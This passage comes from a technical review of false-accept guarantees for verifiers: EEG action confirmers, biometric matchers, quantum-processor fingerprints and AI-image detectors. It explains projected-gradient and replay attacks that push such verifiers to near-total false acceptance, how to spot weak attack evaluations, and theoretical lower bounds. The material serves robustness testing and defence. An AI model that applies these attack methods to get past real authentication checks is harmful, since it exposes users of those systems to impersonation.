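The proof resembles the one for split-conformal calibration, with pairs taking the place of single scores. Assume that the probe and the reference belong to two different identities, that neither identity appears in the calibration set, and that all m + 2 images are exchangeable. Relabelling the images then leaves the joint distribution of the scores unchanged, and a relabelling can move the trial pair to the position of any other pair. The trial pair therefore behaves like one picked at random from the N pairs. At most k pairs can have a rank of k or better, so

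FAR ≤ k/N ≤ α

The proof requires the score to be symmetric, meaning that swapping the two images does not change it. The pairs do not have to be independent.

COVE handles hubs by comparing the probe and the reference with the calibration images as well as with each other. If the probe is a hub, many of those comparisons also score highly, which moves the trial pair down the ranking.

Khazem tested COVE on six image collections (products, birds, cars, clothes, landmarks and general objects) with eight pretrained image models. When the calibration and test identities came from the same population, the measured FAR was close to the exact bound, with a median ratio of 1.001 over 903 comparisons and no significant deviation. The usual method takes a quantile over all calibration pairs, and it produced FARs up to 2.87 times the target. Adding a 95 per cent confidence margin that treats the pairs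 as independent did not fix this. With at least 3,000 identities, the FAR still exceeded the target for a median of 42 per cent of calibration sets, when it should have done so for at most 5 per cent.

COVE also accepted about as many genuine pairs as an ideal threshold chosen with knowledge of the whole population, even at targets where the valid calibration-only methods accepted nothing. But the absolute rates were often low. With 1,000 product identities and a target of .00001, COVE accepted between 6 and 10 per cent of genuine pairs, depending on the model. Khazem raised one model's rate from 6 to 22 per cent by adjusting the scores to penalize images that resemble many others in a separate set. This adjustment preserves the bound, but it lowered the true-accept rate in about a quarter of the settings tested.

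The extra refusals fall on identities that resemble many others. Of the genuine pairs that the ideal threshold accepted, COVE accepted 96 per cent when no comparison with a calibration image scored as high as the pair, but only 65 per cent when at least three did. The guarantee is also marginal. For a given calibration set, COVE's measured FAR exceeded its level a median of 46 per cent of the time.

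The experiments did not include faces, voices or brain signals. Tai's confirmer scores a window for an action and has no stored reference, so COVE would apply only to a confirmation step that compares the new signal with one the user recorded earlier.

### An attacker with one fixed probe

Khazem says COVE's guarantee covers zero-effort impostors but not targeted look-alikes or presentation attacks, in which someone shows the sensor a photograph or a mask. But one result in the paper gives some protection against an attacker who chooses the probe.

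Fix the probe, and suppose that the m calibration images and the reference are exchangeable given that probe. Then the probe's m + 1 scores against them are exchangeable too. COVE accepts only if the score against the reference is among the k highest of these, so

Pr[accept, given the probe] ≤ k/(m + 1)

With m = 1,000 and α = .00001, this is 5/1,001, or about 0.5 per cent. That is 500 times the target, but it holds even for a hub, which could get past a fixed threshold with probability ρ.

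Khazem states the result for almost every probe that the population could produce. The proof uses only the exchangeability of the calibration images and the reference, so it should also cover an artificial probe such as a master face, though the paper does not claim this. The attacker may know the algorithm and the population but must choose the probe without information about the particular reference or calibration set.

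The chance that at least one of ten such probes succeeds is at most 5 per cent, by the sum rule for repeated attempts. This is true even if the attacker chooses each probe after seeing the previous one fail, because the only answer he gets before he succeeds is "reject", so he could have written the whole list in advance. If the system also reveals scores, he can learn about the reference from them, and the bound no longer applies.

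A larger calibration set weakens this bound at the same target, because k grows with the square of m. With 10,000 identities, k is 500 and the limit for one probe is 5 per cent. To guarantee a limit of one in 100,000 for every probe, a designer would need a much stricter target and at least 99,999 calibration identities.

An attacker who knows the reference can choose a probe because it resembles that image, and the reference is then no longer exchangeable with the calibration images. An exact copy of the reference would get the highest possible similarity, and COVE would almost certainly accept it. An attacker who knows only the calibration images could search for an input that resembles much of the population but none of those images, so that the comparisons meant to expose a hub would all score low.

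### Changes between calibration and use

Khazem also tested COVE on a different population from the one used for calibration, calibrating on six product categories and testing on six others. The FAR ranged from 0.33 to 2.48 times COVE's level. It was always below the level with one image model and usually above it with another, and a designer could not have known in advance which to expect.

The same thing can happen to a confirmer over time, as electrodes shift or the user gets tired. The possible damage depends on the total variation distance between the negative scores at calibration and in use, which is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions assign to any event. A false accept is such an event, so

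FAR in use ≤ α + total variation distance

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the equivalent bound for prediction sets. The bound adds the distance to the target, so the same distance causes a larger relative increase when the target is stricter. A distance of .02 could raise a FAR of .05 to .07, and a FAR of .001 to .021, which is 21 times the target. The paper notes that estimating the distance is impractical without knowing the two distributions.

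*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) handles gradual drift by giving older calibration examples less weight. The loss of coverage stays small if the drift is slow, and after a sudden change it becomes small once enough new examples have arrived. The weighting also shrinks the effective calibration set. If each example counts 1 per cent less than the next newer one, the weights of all past examples add up to at most 99, so the method cannot support a target below .01.

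Recalibrating at the start of each session avoids drift between sessions. With Tai's 3.2-second windows, recording the minimum of 19 negatives for a target of .05 would take about a minute per action, but recording the 999 needed for .001 would take 53 minutes. The bound would still average over each session, so an attacker could wait until the electrodes had slipped.

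## How gradient attacks measure the false-accept rate

An attacker who can alter the confirmation input can take any window that the confirmer should reject and search for a small change that makes the confirmer accept it. If he knows the confirmer's parameters, he usually searches with projected gradient descent (PGD). Testers measure the false-accept rate (FAR) under attack by running the same search and counting how often it succeeds.

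### The algorithm

Write s(x) for the confirmer's score for the requested action. The attacker starts from a negative window x₀ and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the score at the current input.
2. Move every number by a fixed step η in the direction that raises the score.
3. Wherever a number has moved more than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit.

In one line, with "clip" standing for the third step:

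xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + η × sign(∇s(xₖ)), x₀ − ε, x₀ + ε)

The second step uses only the sign of the gradient because the maximum norm gives every number its own allowance. Moving a number that hardly matters uses up nothing that the attacker could have spent on a more important one. (The method has "descent" in its name because programmers usually write it as lowering an error, which here means the same as raising the score.)

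The search can get stuck at an input where no small step raises the score, even though a higher-scoring input exists elsewhere within the budget. Attackers therefore often run it several times from random starting points near x₀ and keep the best result.

Tai used 40 steps of .005 each. With a budget of .08, a number that moves in the same direction at every step reaches its limit after 16 steps. The other 24 steps let the attack reverse numbers whose gradient has changed sign.

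### Why tiny changes are enough

A linear confirmer shows where the attack gets its strength. Suppose the confirmer multiplies each of the 8,192 numbers in an EEG window by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum (the logit) into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function. Suppose also that every weight is either +.01 or −.01. The attacker raises the numbers with positive weights by .08 and lowers the others by .08. Each change moves the logit by .0008, and all of them move it the same way:

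8,192 × .01 × .08 ≈ 6.6

A window with a score of .047 has a logit of about −3.0. The attack raises the logit to about 3.5, a score of .97. With a budget of .04 the score would be .57, and with .02 it would be .20.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each number moves up or down by .08 at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the logit typically moves by about .07. An upward move of that size would raise the score from .047 to about .050. The attack moves the logit about 90 times as far as the noise does. This ratio is roughly the square root of the number of inputs, 8,192, so the attack's advantage grows with the number of inputs. If a confirmer read only 100 numbers, with the same weights, the attack would move its logit by .08.

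The attack also moves the logit much further than ordinary variation between windows does. If the 8,192 numbers varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, the logit would have a standard deviation of about .9. The attacker changes each number by only 8 per cent of its standard deviation, but this moves the logit by about seven times the logit's standard deviation.

A single large step would be enough against a linear confirmer, because its gradient is the same everywhere. A neural network's gradient changes as the input changes, so PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

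### The attack on the confirmation window

In Tai's archetypes C and C′, the attacker can perturb the confirmation window as well as the command window, with a budget of .08 for each. They otherwise match archetypes A (same person and session) and B (different person), respectively, including the target FAR of .05.

The FAR was .998 in archetype C (95 per cent confidence interval .991 to .999) and .999 in archetype C′ (.993 to 1.000). Of the 800 cases in each test, 798 and 799 were false accepts, compared with 42 and 38 in archetypes A and B. It made no difference whether a different person supplied the confirmation window, because the attack targets the confirmer and does not depend on the command window.

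These results show that calibration on untouched windows fails at this budget. Strictly speaking, the guarantee fails at much smaller budgets too, because the threshold already accepts about 5 per cent of untouched negatives, and pushing a few more over it takes the FAR above the target. But a designer would want to know whether a budget of .01 raises the FAR to .06 or to .60, and Tai reports no budgets between 0 and .08 for the confirmation window.

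A sweep of attack budgets on the command window gives a rough hint. The attack made the main decoder read the target action in 80.5 per cent of cases at a budget of .02, 95.1 per cent at .04 and 99.9 per cent at .08. Small budgets clearly had some effect, but the .02 figure overstates it because half of these windows showed the target action to begin with. A confirmer is also harder to fool than a decoder, because the target action must both rank first and have a score that reaches the threshold.

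Tai writes that a budget of .08 is enough to defeat both confirmers, TinyEEGNetB and EEGNetV4. The results for archetypes C and C′ appear to come from TinyEEGNetB alone, because their untouched counterpart has the same FAR as that network, .053. EEGNetV4 would probably fail too, but the paper gives no separate figure for it.

### Smoothing, filtering and timing

The attacker in these tests edits the stored numbers directly. A real attacker might have to inject a signal into the electrodes or the cable, where filters and timing errors would distort it. Tai tried several such distortions, but only on the command window, where the attack had to make two decoders agree on the wrong fist. In the first seven tests, Tai built the constraint into the attack. In the table, size is the perturbation's standard deviation divided by the signal's.

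| Constraint on the perturbation | Attack success | Size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | .088 |
| Smoothed over 9 samples | .883 | .059 |
| Smoothed over 17 samples | .696 | .056 |
| Limited to 4–40 Hz | 1.000 | .074 |
| Limited to 8–30 Hz | .995 | .067 |
| Gradual onset | 1.000 | .078 |
| Smoothed over 9 samples and limited to 8–30 Hz | .156 | .004 |

Smoothing and band limits each had little effect alone, but together they cut the attack's success rate to .156. The search probably handled the two constraints badly, so the lower rate does not show that a system with both filters is safe. The combined attack barely used its budget, producing a perturbation less than a tenth the size of the others, though the constraints allow a larger one. For example, a 10 Hz wave lies inside the band, and a nine-sample moving average would remove less than half its height. A better search would probably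 succeed more often.

Timing errors also made the attack less effective. Shifting the finished perturbation by four samples, or 25 milliseconds, cut the success rate from 1.000 to .196 in one direction and .183 in the other. For the attack limited to 8–30 Hz, the rate fell to about .02. But the perturbation smoothed over nine samples still had a success rate of .76 after the same shift. None of these attacks was designed to survive a shift, and an attacker who expected one could search for a perturbation that works at several alignments.

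All of this concerns attacks on the command window. An attack on the confirmation window must fool a different model and reach a threshold, so it might survive filters and shifts better or worse.

### What an attack can prove

Let F(ε) be the worst-case FAR at budget ε, meaning the share of negatives for which some perturbation within the budget makes the confirmer accept. PGD tries some of those perturbations and may miss the ones that work. So, apart from chance variation in the sample of negatives,

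FAR measured under PGD ≤ F(ε)

If the measured rate is above α, then F(ε) is above α too, and a guarantee of α at that budget is false. A measured rate below α doesn't establish the guarantee, because F(ε) could still be anywhere between the measured rate and 1.

How far the measured rate falls short depends on the attack. Against one of Tai's command decoders, PGD produced the wrong action in every case. With 200 queries per case, an attacker who could see only the decoder's scores produced it in 43 per cent of cases, and one who could see only whether the system acted produced it in 7 per cent. A tester who had run only the last attack might have called the decoder fairly robust.

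F(ε) can never fall as the budget grows, because every perturbation allowed at a small budget is also allowed at a larger one. Testers can therefore check for a weak attack without knowing the true value of F(ε). If the measured rate falls by more than chance can explain, the attack at the larger budget has missed false accepts that were found at the smaller one.

### A failed attack on quantum fingerprints

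Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Raw-Curve Quantum Fingerprints*, provide an example. A customer of a quantum cloud service cannot see which processor runs a job, so a dishonest provider could substitute a worse one. The paper's verifier runs a set of test circuits and collects 1,468 statistics from the results. It compares this fingerprint with the average fingerprints of three known processors and computes

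confidence = 1 − (distance to the claimed processor) / (distance to the nearest other processor)

The verifier accepts the claim if the confidence reaches a threshold set separately for each processor. Without an attack, none of the 50 test fingerprints was closer to a wrong processor than to the right one, so the false-accept rate was zero.

The attacker takes a fingerprint from one processor and perturbs it to try to pass it off as one from another processor, chosen at random. Ma and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD) with 40 steps and two random restarts, and measured how often the altered fingerprint was accepted. One version of the attack limited the perturbation's Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes. For the processor TianYan-176, this version's success rate was .083 at limits of .5, 1 and 2, and .000 at a limit of 3.

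The true worst-case rate cannot fall like that, but the drop alone is weak evidence that the attack is poor. TianYan-176 had only 12 test fingerprints, so .083 is a single success, and the random choice of target could explain why it disappeared.

A comparison with the other version of the attack is much stronger evidence. That version limited each statistic separately, to ε times its standard deviation sⱼ in the training data. The Euclidean version limited the total change to ε times the Euclidean length of the list of standard deviations:

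- separate limits: |δⱼ| ≤ ε × sⱼ for every j
- Euclidean limit: √(Σ δⱼ²) ≤ ε × √(Σ sⱼ²)

Under the paper's definitions, squaring the separate limits and adding them up gives the Euclidean limit, so every perturbation available to the attack with separate limits was also available to the Euclidean attack at the same ε. Yet at ε = 3, the attack with separate limits got all 50 fingerprints accepted, while the Euclidean attack got none accepted. For every fingerprint, therefore, some perturbation within the Euclidean limit would have worked, but the Euclidean attack failed to find one.

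Ma and colleagues conclude that their threshold detects Euclidean attacks almost perfectly, but their other results contradict this. The two searches had the same goal, so the problem is probably how the Euclidean search moved, for instance its step size.

The paper contains a second mismatch of the same kind. It reports that an attack with separate limits never succeeded when it only had to make the verifier pick any wrong processor, but that the attack aimed at a particular wrong processor succeeded every time at ε = 1.5 and above. Each of those successes also counts as picking a wrong processor, so the success rate of zero for the easier goal was due to a poor search.

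### How to recognise a weak attack

Running the attack at several budgets, including a very large one, takes little compute. Once the budget is large enough to turn any negative into a genuine confirmation, the success rate should be 1 for any confirmer that accepts genuine users. If a PGD attack still fails at that budget, it has a defect, and its results at smaller budgets are unreliable.

The tester restarts the attack from random points to check whether the search has finished. If ten starts find clearly more false accepts than one, a hundred might find more still, so the tester should keep adding starts until the rate levels off.

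Testing with gradient-free attacks guards against misleading gradients. Suppose a designer rounds the confirmer's score to two decimal places. Very small changes to the input then usually leave the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD does not change the input. The FAR under PGD would equal the FAR without an attack, even though the confirmer is about as easy to fool as before. Rounding would not stop an attacker who tries larger random changes and keeps those that raise the score. With full access to a model, PGD should normally beat such methods, as it did against Tai's decoder. If it loses to them, its gradients are probably unreliable.

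The search also has to optimise the quantity that the verifier checks. Ma and colleagues' attack minimised the distance to the target processor, but the verifier uses a ratio of two distances, so halving both leaves the confidence unchanged. An attack adapted to this verifier would maximise the confidence directly. If a system has several checks, an adapted attack has to satisfy all of them at once.

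An attack that passes all these tests may still miss the worst case. Proving that no perturbation within a budget can cause a false accept requires a certificate, which is a mathematical bound on how far the score can move.

### Results on other verifiers

Small perturbations often have large effects. Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, tested 20 detectors that classify images as authentic or AI-generated. Such a detector serves as a verification step when someone tries to pass off a generated image as real, and a false accept is a generated image that it classifies as authentic.

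The test set had 1,000 images of each kind. The attack could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The researchers applied it to every image that a detector had classified correctly. OmniAID, the most accurate detector before the attack, had wrongly accepted 83 of the 1,000 generated images. Under attack, it accepted all of them, and D3, which did best, accepted 976.

The table compares some of these detectors with the two verifiers described above. The quantum figures combine all three processors and use the attack with separate limits. The true-accept rates are for unattacked inputs.

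| Verifier | Budget | True-accept rate | FAR before | FAR under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyEEGNetB | .08 standard deviations | .335 | .053 | .998 |
| OmniAID | 8/255 | .948 | .083 | 1.000 |
| AEROBLADE | 8/255 | .778 | .222 | 1.000 |
| D3 | 8/255 | .942 | .264 | .976 |
| SICA | 8/255 | .924 | .284 | 1.000 |
| PROBE | 8/255 | .990 | .461 | 1.000 |
| Quantum fingerprint | .5 standard deviations | .92 | .00 | .12 |
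| Quantum fingerprint | 1 standard deviation | .92 | .00 | .48 |
| Quantum fingerprint | 1.5 standard deviations | .92 | .00 | .94 |

A low FAR before the attack offered no protection. One detector, FIRE, wrongly accepted only 2 generated images before the attack and 999 under it. (Its low starting figure meant little anyway, because it also rejected every authentic image.)

The quantum verifier withstood much larger changes relative to the spread of its data, but that doesn't make it the better design. The budgets measure different things, and the quantum verifier's figures come from a study in which two other attacks missed perturbations that worked, so its true FAR at half a standard deviation could be well above .12.

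An attacker without access to the verifier's gradients can use those of another model, which works to the extent that different networks respond to similar changes. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest whose organisers created all the attacked images using a public model, ArcFace, and then presented them to systems that had not been used to make them. The final test included 220,000 impersonation attempts. Three of its four attack methods were new to the contestants, because a defence trained on known attacks often fails against others.

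Attacks that use gradients from a different model are more realistic than attacks with full access to the target, but they are a weaker test of the worst-case false-accept rate. A perturbation computed on ArcFace may fail against another system even when one computed on that system would succeed. A low success rate in such a test is therefore even weaker evidence about the worst case than a low rate under PGD with full access.

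### Guarantees about a named attack

A designer can still promise something about a particular attack, as Hashmi and colleagues do for their own detector. The detector tries to reproduce a suspect image with known image generators, and certifies the image as authentic only if every generator fails to reproduce it closely. A worse reproduction gets a higher score, and Hashmi and colleagues set the threshold for each generator so that at most 1 per cent of that generator's images would pass.

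To allow for attackers, the researchers run PGD on the generated calibration images, then set the threshold from the attacked scores. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, this raises the threshold from 0.0365 to 0.038. The bound holds for the same reason as in split-conformal calibration, provided the attacker runs the same attack.

If an attacker runs a stronger attack than the one used for calibration, the scores are no longer exchangeable and the bound does not hold. Hashmi and colleagues acknowledge this and propose recalibrating when a stronger attack appears. Recalibrating helps only if the defender learns of the attack before someone uses it.

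The experiments give some reason to think that stronger attacks exist. In one test, the attacker generated 100 images from a single prompt, picked the one with the highest score, and used PGD to raise that score. It rose only from .0148 to .0154, far below either threshold. But the gradients may have been poor, because they came from an approximation of the detector, whose exact reconstruction process was too hard to differentiate. Random noise with a standard deviation of 25 on the 0–255 scale gave a score of .0366, above the lower threshold and just short of the stricter one. Noise that strong is visible and well outside the budget of 8, so it doesn't break the guarantee, but it shows that the score can rise much further than it did with PGD.

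An earlier method, *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), tests a finished model instead of adjusting its threshold. It fixes one attack, one norm and one budget, and lists the settings that the attacker might use, such as the number and size of the attack's steps. For each setting λ, the risk R(λ) is the probability that the model classifies an input correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The method declares the model safe only if the data give good evidence that R(λ) is at most α for every listed setting.

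It computes a p-value for each setting, which measures how compatible the results are with a risk above α, and takes the largest. If some setting really has a risk above α, its p-value is at or below a chosen level ζ with probability at most ζ. The largest p-value is at least as big, so the chance of wrongly declaring the model safe is also at most ζ. With 1,000 images, an α of .10 and a ζ of .05, as in the experiments, a model passes only if no setting of the attack succeeds on more than about 80 images.

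For a confirmation step, the designer would count accepted negatives instead of misclassified images, which would give a statistically sound bound on the FAR under that attack. The bound would not apply to other attacks. Feng and colleagues found that attacks with full access to a model did more harm than gradient-free ones, even with smaller budgets, so a model that passes against a gradient-free attack could still fail against PGD.

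They deliberately leave the budget out of their list of settings, noting that no method could control the risk if the attacker could choose any budget.

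## The argument that control of the input removes the bound

A better confirmer might survive an attack that defeats a weaker one. With Proposition 3, Tai tries to rule this out for all confirmers by proving that no bound of the split-conformal kind can hold once the attacker can alter the confirmation input. Tai calls the argument folklore, meaning it is already known in the field, and presents only the experiments as new. The proposition as written is false, but a slightly weaker version is true and easy to prove.

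### The proposition and its proof

The proposition makes two assumptions about the confirmer:

- Its score is differentiable near the inputs that it will receive.
- For every threshold that calibration might choose, at least one negative window has a score below the threshold and a non-zero gradient.

The proof adds that some input scores at or above the threshold, because genuine confirmations do.

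Tai then starts from a negative window X* below the threshold. Some input reaches the threshold, so there is a finite budget ε*(X*) within which the attacker can turn X* into such an input, and PGD with that budget finds it. Tai defines ε* as the supremum of these budgets over all negatives, which is the smallest budget that covers every one of them. As the attacker's budget rises to ε*, the false-accept rate (FAR) rises to 1. No bound of the form

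FAR ≤ α + g

can then hold, if the correction g may depend on the size of the calibration set but not on what the attacker does. (A bound of 1 always holds, so the claim concerns bounds below 1.)

### Checking the steps

If the verifier accepts some input a, every negative x lies at a finite distance from a, and an attacker with a perturbation budget at least that large can replace x with a. This doesn't require a useful gradient, so it works against a random forest, which has none, as well as against a neural network.

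A non-zero gradient shows only that a small step raises the score. Projected gradient descent (PGD) can still get stuck below the threshold, however large the budget, and random restarts do not guarantee success. The proof doesn't need PGD, though, because an attacker who already has an accepted input can submit it.

The proof also shows only that the score can reach the threshold, while Tai's rule also requires the requested action to have the top score. Ignoring that requirement was safe for an upper bound on the FAR, but it leaves this proof incomplete, because the confirmer might still reject an input whose score reaches the threshold. Starting from an accepted input fixes this problem.

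The step from one negative to all of them is more serious. Suppose the negatives are single numbers from a standard normal distribution, the score rises smoothly with the number, and the confirmer accepts anything at or above 1.645. This confirmer meets every premise. Its worst-case FAR at budget ε is the share of negatives at or above 1.645 − ε:

| Budget ε | Worst-case FAR |
|---|---|
| 0 | .050 |
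| .1 | .061 |
| .5 | .126 |
| 1 | .259 |
| 4 | .991 |

The rate never reaches 1 because, whatever the budget, some negatives lie further than that from 1.645. The supremum of these distances is infinite, so the finite ε* in the proposition does not exist. This flaw matters little in practice, because digital recordings have a fixed range and a budget as wide as that range is enough to reach any recording.

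Tai also states the result for every α between 0 and 1. But when α is too small for the number of calibration negatives, a valid rule rejects everything, so its FAR is zero at any budget.

Finally, Tai infers from the attacks on the confirmation window that ε* is at most .08. The proof's definition requires ε* to be large enough for every negative, and a test on 800 windows cannot show that .08 is, especially when the attack failed on one or two of them. The proposition also gives no value for ε*, so it did not predict the result, although Tai suggests it did.

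### Bounds that depend on the budget

These errors can be fixed. The more important problem is that Tai concludes too much from the result. Tai introduces the proposition by saying that the bound fails for "any nontrivial" budget, but the proposition covers only budgets of ε* or more. In the example with normal negatives, a budget of .1 raises the FAR from .050 to .061. A designer could therefore guarantee a FAR of at most .061 while assuming nothing about the attacker except the budget.

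The corrected claim is that, for any level below 1 and any fixed verifier that accepts at least one input, a large enough finite budget lets an attacker who knows an accepted input push the FAR above that level.

To prove this, let a be the accepted input. The attacker starts from a negative and submits a instead whenever the distance between the two is within his budget. Every negative is a finite distance from a, so the share of negatives for which he can do this approaches 1 as the budget grows.

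Therefore, no single useful bound can hold for every perturbation budget. But the claim does not rule out a bound that grows with the budget, or a stricter threshold that compensates for a known budget. Tai's Corollary 4 calls non-controllability necessary, but it is necessary only for a bound that does not depend on the budget.

### A limit on every verifier

The corrected claim concerns an attacker who knows how to get past a particular verifier. A different argument gives a limit that applies to every verifier, even if the attacker knows nothing about the verifier.

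Let G be the distribution of genuine inputs and A the distribution of the attacker's altered inputs. A verifier accepts some set S of inputs. Its true-accept rate is G(S), the probability that a genuine input falls in S, and its FAR under attack is A(S). So

true-accept rate − FAR under attack = G(S) − A(S) ≤ max over all sets S′ of [G(S′) − A(S′)]

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between G and A, the same quantity that measures drift between calibration and use. Rearranging gives

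FAR under attack ≥ true-accept rate − total variation distance

Accepting some inputs at random does not help. If the verifier accepts input x with probability r(x), the difference between the two rates is the sum over x of r(x) × [G(x) − A(x)]. This sum is largest, and equals the total variation distance, when r(x) is 1 wherever G(x) exceeds A(x) and 0 elsewhere.

The proof doesn't depend on the model, its training data or its computing power, so the limit also applies to a human examiner who sees the same input. To exploit this limit, the attacker has to make his inputs, as a group, resemble genuine ones.

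### An example with four possible inputs

Suppose the input is a whole number from 0 to 3, with these probabilities:

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0 | .1 | .3 | .6 |
| Negative | .6 | .3 | .1 | 0 |

Without an attack, the value 2 is more probable among genuine inputs than among negatives by .2, and the value 3 by .6. The total variation distance is therefore .8. A verifier that accepts 2 and 3 has a true-accept rate of .9 and a FAR of .1. The difference between these rates is .8, which equals the limit.

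If the attacker can change the number by at most 1, he can add 1 to every negative, so that the altered inputs are 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities .6, .3 and .1. Genuine inputs are then more common than altered ones only at 3, by .5, so the distance falls to .5. The next table gives the smallest distance he can reach with each budget, and the rates for two verifiers when he knows which one he faces.

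| Largest change | Smallest total variation distance | Accept only 3: true-accept rate | Accept only 3: FAR under attack | Accept 2 and 3: true-accept rate | Accept 2 and 3: FAR under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .8 | .6 | 0 | .9 | .1 |
| 1 | .5 | .6 | .1 | .9 | .4 |
| 2 | .2 | .6 | .4 | .9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | .6 | 1 | .9 | 1 |

The difference between a verifier's two rates never exceeds the distance in its row, but it can be smaller. With a largest change of 1 and a target of .05, the limit would allow a true-accept rate of .55, but the best possible rule, which accepts half of the 3s at random, reaches only .30.

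### Replay

The extreme case is an attacker who records genuine confirmations and plays one back. If the copies are perfect and the verifier cannot distinguish old signals from new ones, A equals G and the total variation distance is zero. The true-accept rate then cannot exceed the FAR under attack, so if that FAR is at most α, the true-accept rate is also at most α.

Tai did not test replay, but the two confirmers would accept perfect replays as often as they accept genuine windows. At a target of .05, those rates are .335 for TinyEEGNetB and .370 for EEGNetV4. A more accurate confirmer would do worse against replay, because one that accepted 99 per cent of genuine confirmations would also accept 99 per cent of the copies.

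Calibration cannot fix this. If a designer added replayed windows to the calibration set as negatives, the split-conformal bound would cover replays, but the threshold would be so high that only about 5 per cent of replayed windows and about 5 per cent of genuine ones would pass.

These rates apply to an attacker who picks a recording at random. If he has seen the system accept a particular recording, he can submit it again, and a verifier that always gives the same answer to the same input will accept it every time.

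If the copies are imperfect, a verifier can accept genuine signals more often than copies. Suppose nine copies in ten are perfect and the tenth has an obvious flaw that no genuine signal has. The distance is then .1, so with a false-accept target of .05, the true-accept rate can be at most .15.

### How close the attacker can get within a budget

An attacker with a limited budget has to make the distribution of negatives as close as possible to the distribution of genuine inputs without moving any input too far. This is an optimal transport problem. The classic version is to find the way to turn one pile of earth into another of a different shape with the least work.

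Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, used it to find the smallest error that any classifier can achieve under attack. They consider two equally likely classes and an attacker who may alter examples of both. If he can alter an example of one class and an example of the other into the same input, a classifier can get at most one of the two right. So they pair up the two distributions, with a cost of 0 for a pair that the attacker can make identical and 1 for any other pair. Let C be the smallest possible average cost. Their Theorem 1 states that

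C = 1 − 2 × (smallest error of any classifier)

and that some classifier reaches this error.

In verification terms, C is the largest possible gap between the true-accept rate and the FAR when the attacker may also alter genuine inputs to get them rejected. This attacker is stronger than one who only wants false accepts. In the example with four inputs, a budget of 1 lets him move both a negative at 0 and a genuine input at 2 to 1. C is then .2 and the smallest error is .4, whereas the gap is .5 if he alters only negatives. Applying the theorem directly to a confirmation step would therefore overstate how hard the problem is.

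Their second theorem covers two normal distributions with the same covariance and different means. The attacker's best strategy is to shift every example by the same amount, and the best classifier is linear. If the numbers in each example are independent and the budget limits the maximum norm, the shift erases every difference in means that fits within the budget.

This has a striking consequence for signals with thousands of samples. Suppose an EEG window consists of 8,192 independent numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and each has a mean .05 higher in genuine confirmations than in negatives. The best verifier adds them all up. If the attacker alters only negatives, the same reasoning gives:

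| Budget ε | Total variation distance | Best true-accept rate with a FAR of .05 under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .976 | .998 |
| .02 | .825 | .858 |
| .04 | .349 | .230 |
| .05 or more | 0 | .050 |

An almost perfect verifier becomes useless at a budget of .05, and no redesign would make it useful while it relies only on this signal. But if the same overall difference were concentrated in 16 of the numbers, each with a mean 1.13 higher in genuine confirmations, a verifier that used only those 16 could still accept more than 99 per cent of genuine inputs at a budget of .08.

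Real EEG samples are not independent, and nobody has established which case Tai's recordings resemble. The FAR of .998 at a budget of .08 could mean that the signal contains too little robust information, or that the confirmer relies on the wrong parts of it. A better confirmer would help only if the second explanation is right.

By the same mathematics, a verifier designed for a budget of .08 should ignore differences in means smaller than that, even though they are useful when nobody is attacking. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that the best classifier therefore changes with the budget, and that robustness can reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs.

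### Estimates from real images

Bhagoji and colleagues also computed the limit for pairs of classes, such as handwritten 3s and 7s, from three standard image collections, using 2,000 training images per class. They measured the attacker's budget by Euclidean distance and compared the limit with the error of networks trained to resist attack. The networks did worse than the limit, and the gap widened as the budget grew. When they used the maximum norm instead, the two classes were so well separated that the limits were of little interest.

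A wide gap suggests that better classifiers are possible, but the method can make the classes look more separate than they are because it pairs individual images, and in high dimensions two samples can be far apart even when their distributions overlap. In the example with 8,192 numbers, a budget of .05 makes the two distributions identical, yet any two recorded windows would almost certainly differ by several units in at least one number. Matching 2,000 windows of each kind would find no pairs and would wrongly suggest that a perfect verifier exists.

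Later work has looked for limits that use more of the data's structure. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) extends the transport approach and gives explicit bounds for distance-limited attacks, based on the geometry of each class in high dimensions. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) starts from the Bayes error, which even the best possible classifier has because some inputs could belong to more than one class. Requiring the same answer throughout a neighbourhood of each input makes the classes overlap more and increases this error.

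For the CIFAR-10 image collection, Zhang and Sun calculate that no classifier can be both correct and provably robust on more than 67.49 per cent of images. The best methods had reached 62.84 per cent by 2023, up from 53.89 per cent in 2017. If the calculation is right, little room for improvement remains. However, the true distribution is unknown, so the calculation relies on an estimate of how much the classes overlap. It also covers all ten classes, so it does not directly contradict Bhagoji and colleagues, who found wide separation between two classes.

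### Longer inputs

More data can help the verifier even when the attacker alters all of it. Barni and Tondi (2014), in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, study a defender who receives a sequence of n symbols and must decide whether it came from a genuine source. The attacker starts with a sequence from another source and may change it by a limited average amount per symbol. As in verification, the attacker alters only the negatives. The defender counts how often each symbol occurs and ignores the order.

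The security margin is the largest average change at which the defender can still make both error rates fall exponentially as n grows. It equals the earth mover's distance between the two sources, which is the smallest average movement that turns one distribution into the other.

Suppose the genuine source produces 1s with probability .7 and the other source with probability .5, a margin of .2. An attacker who can change 20 per cent of the symbols can turn enough 0s into 1s to match the genuine frequency, and a longer sequence doesn't help the defender. Random noise that flips 20 per cent of the symbols would be harmless because it would leave the frequency of 1s at .5.

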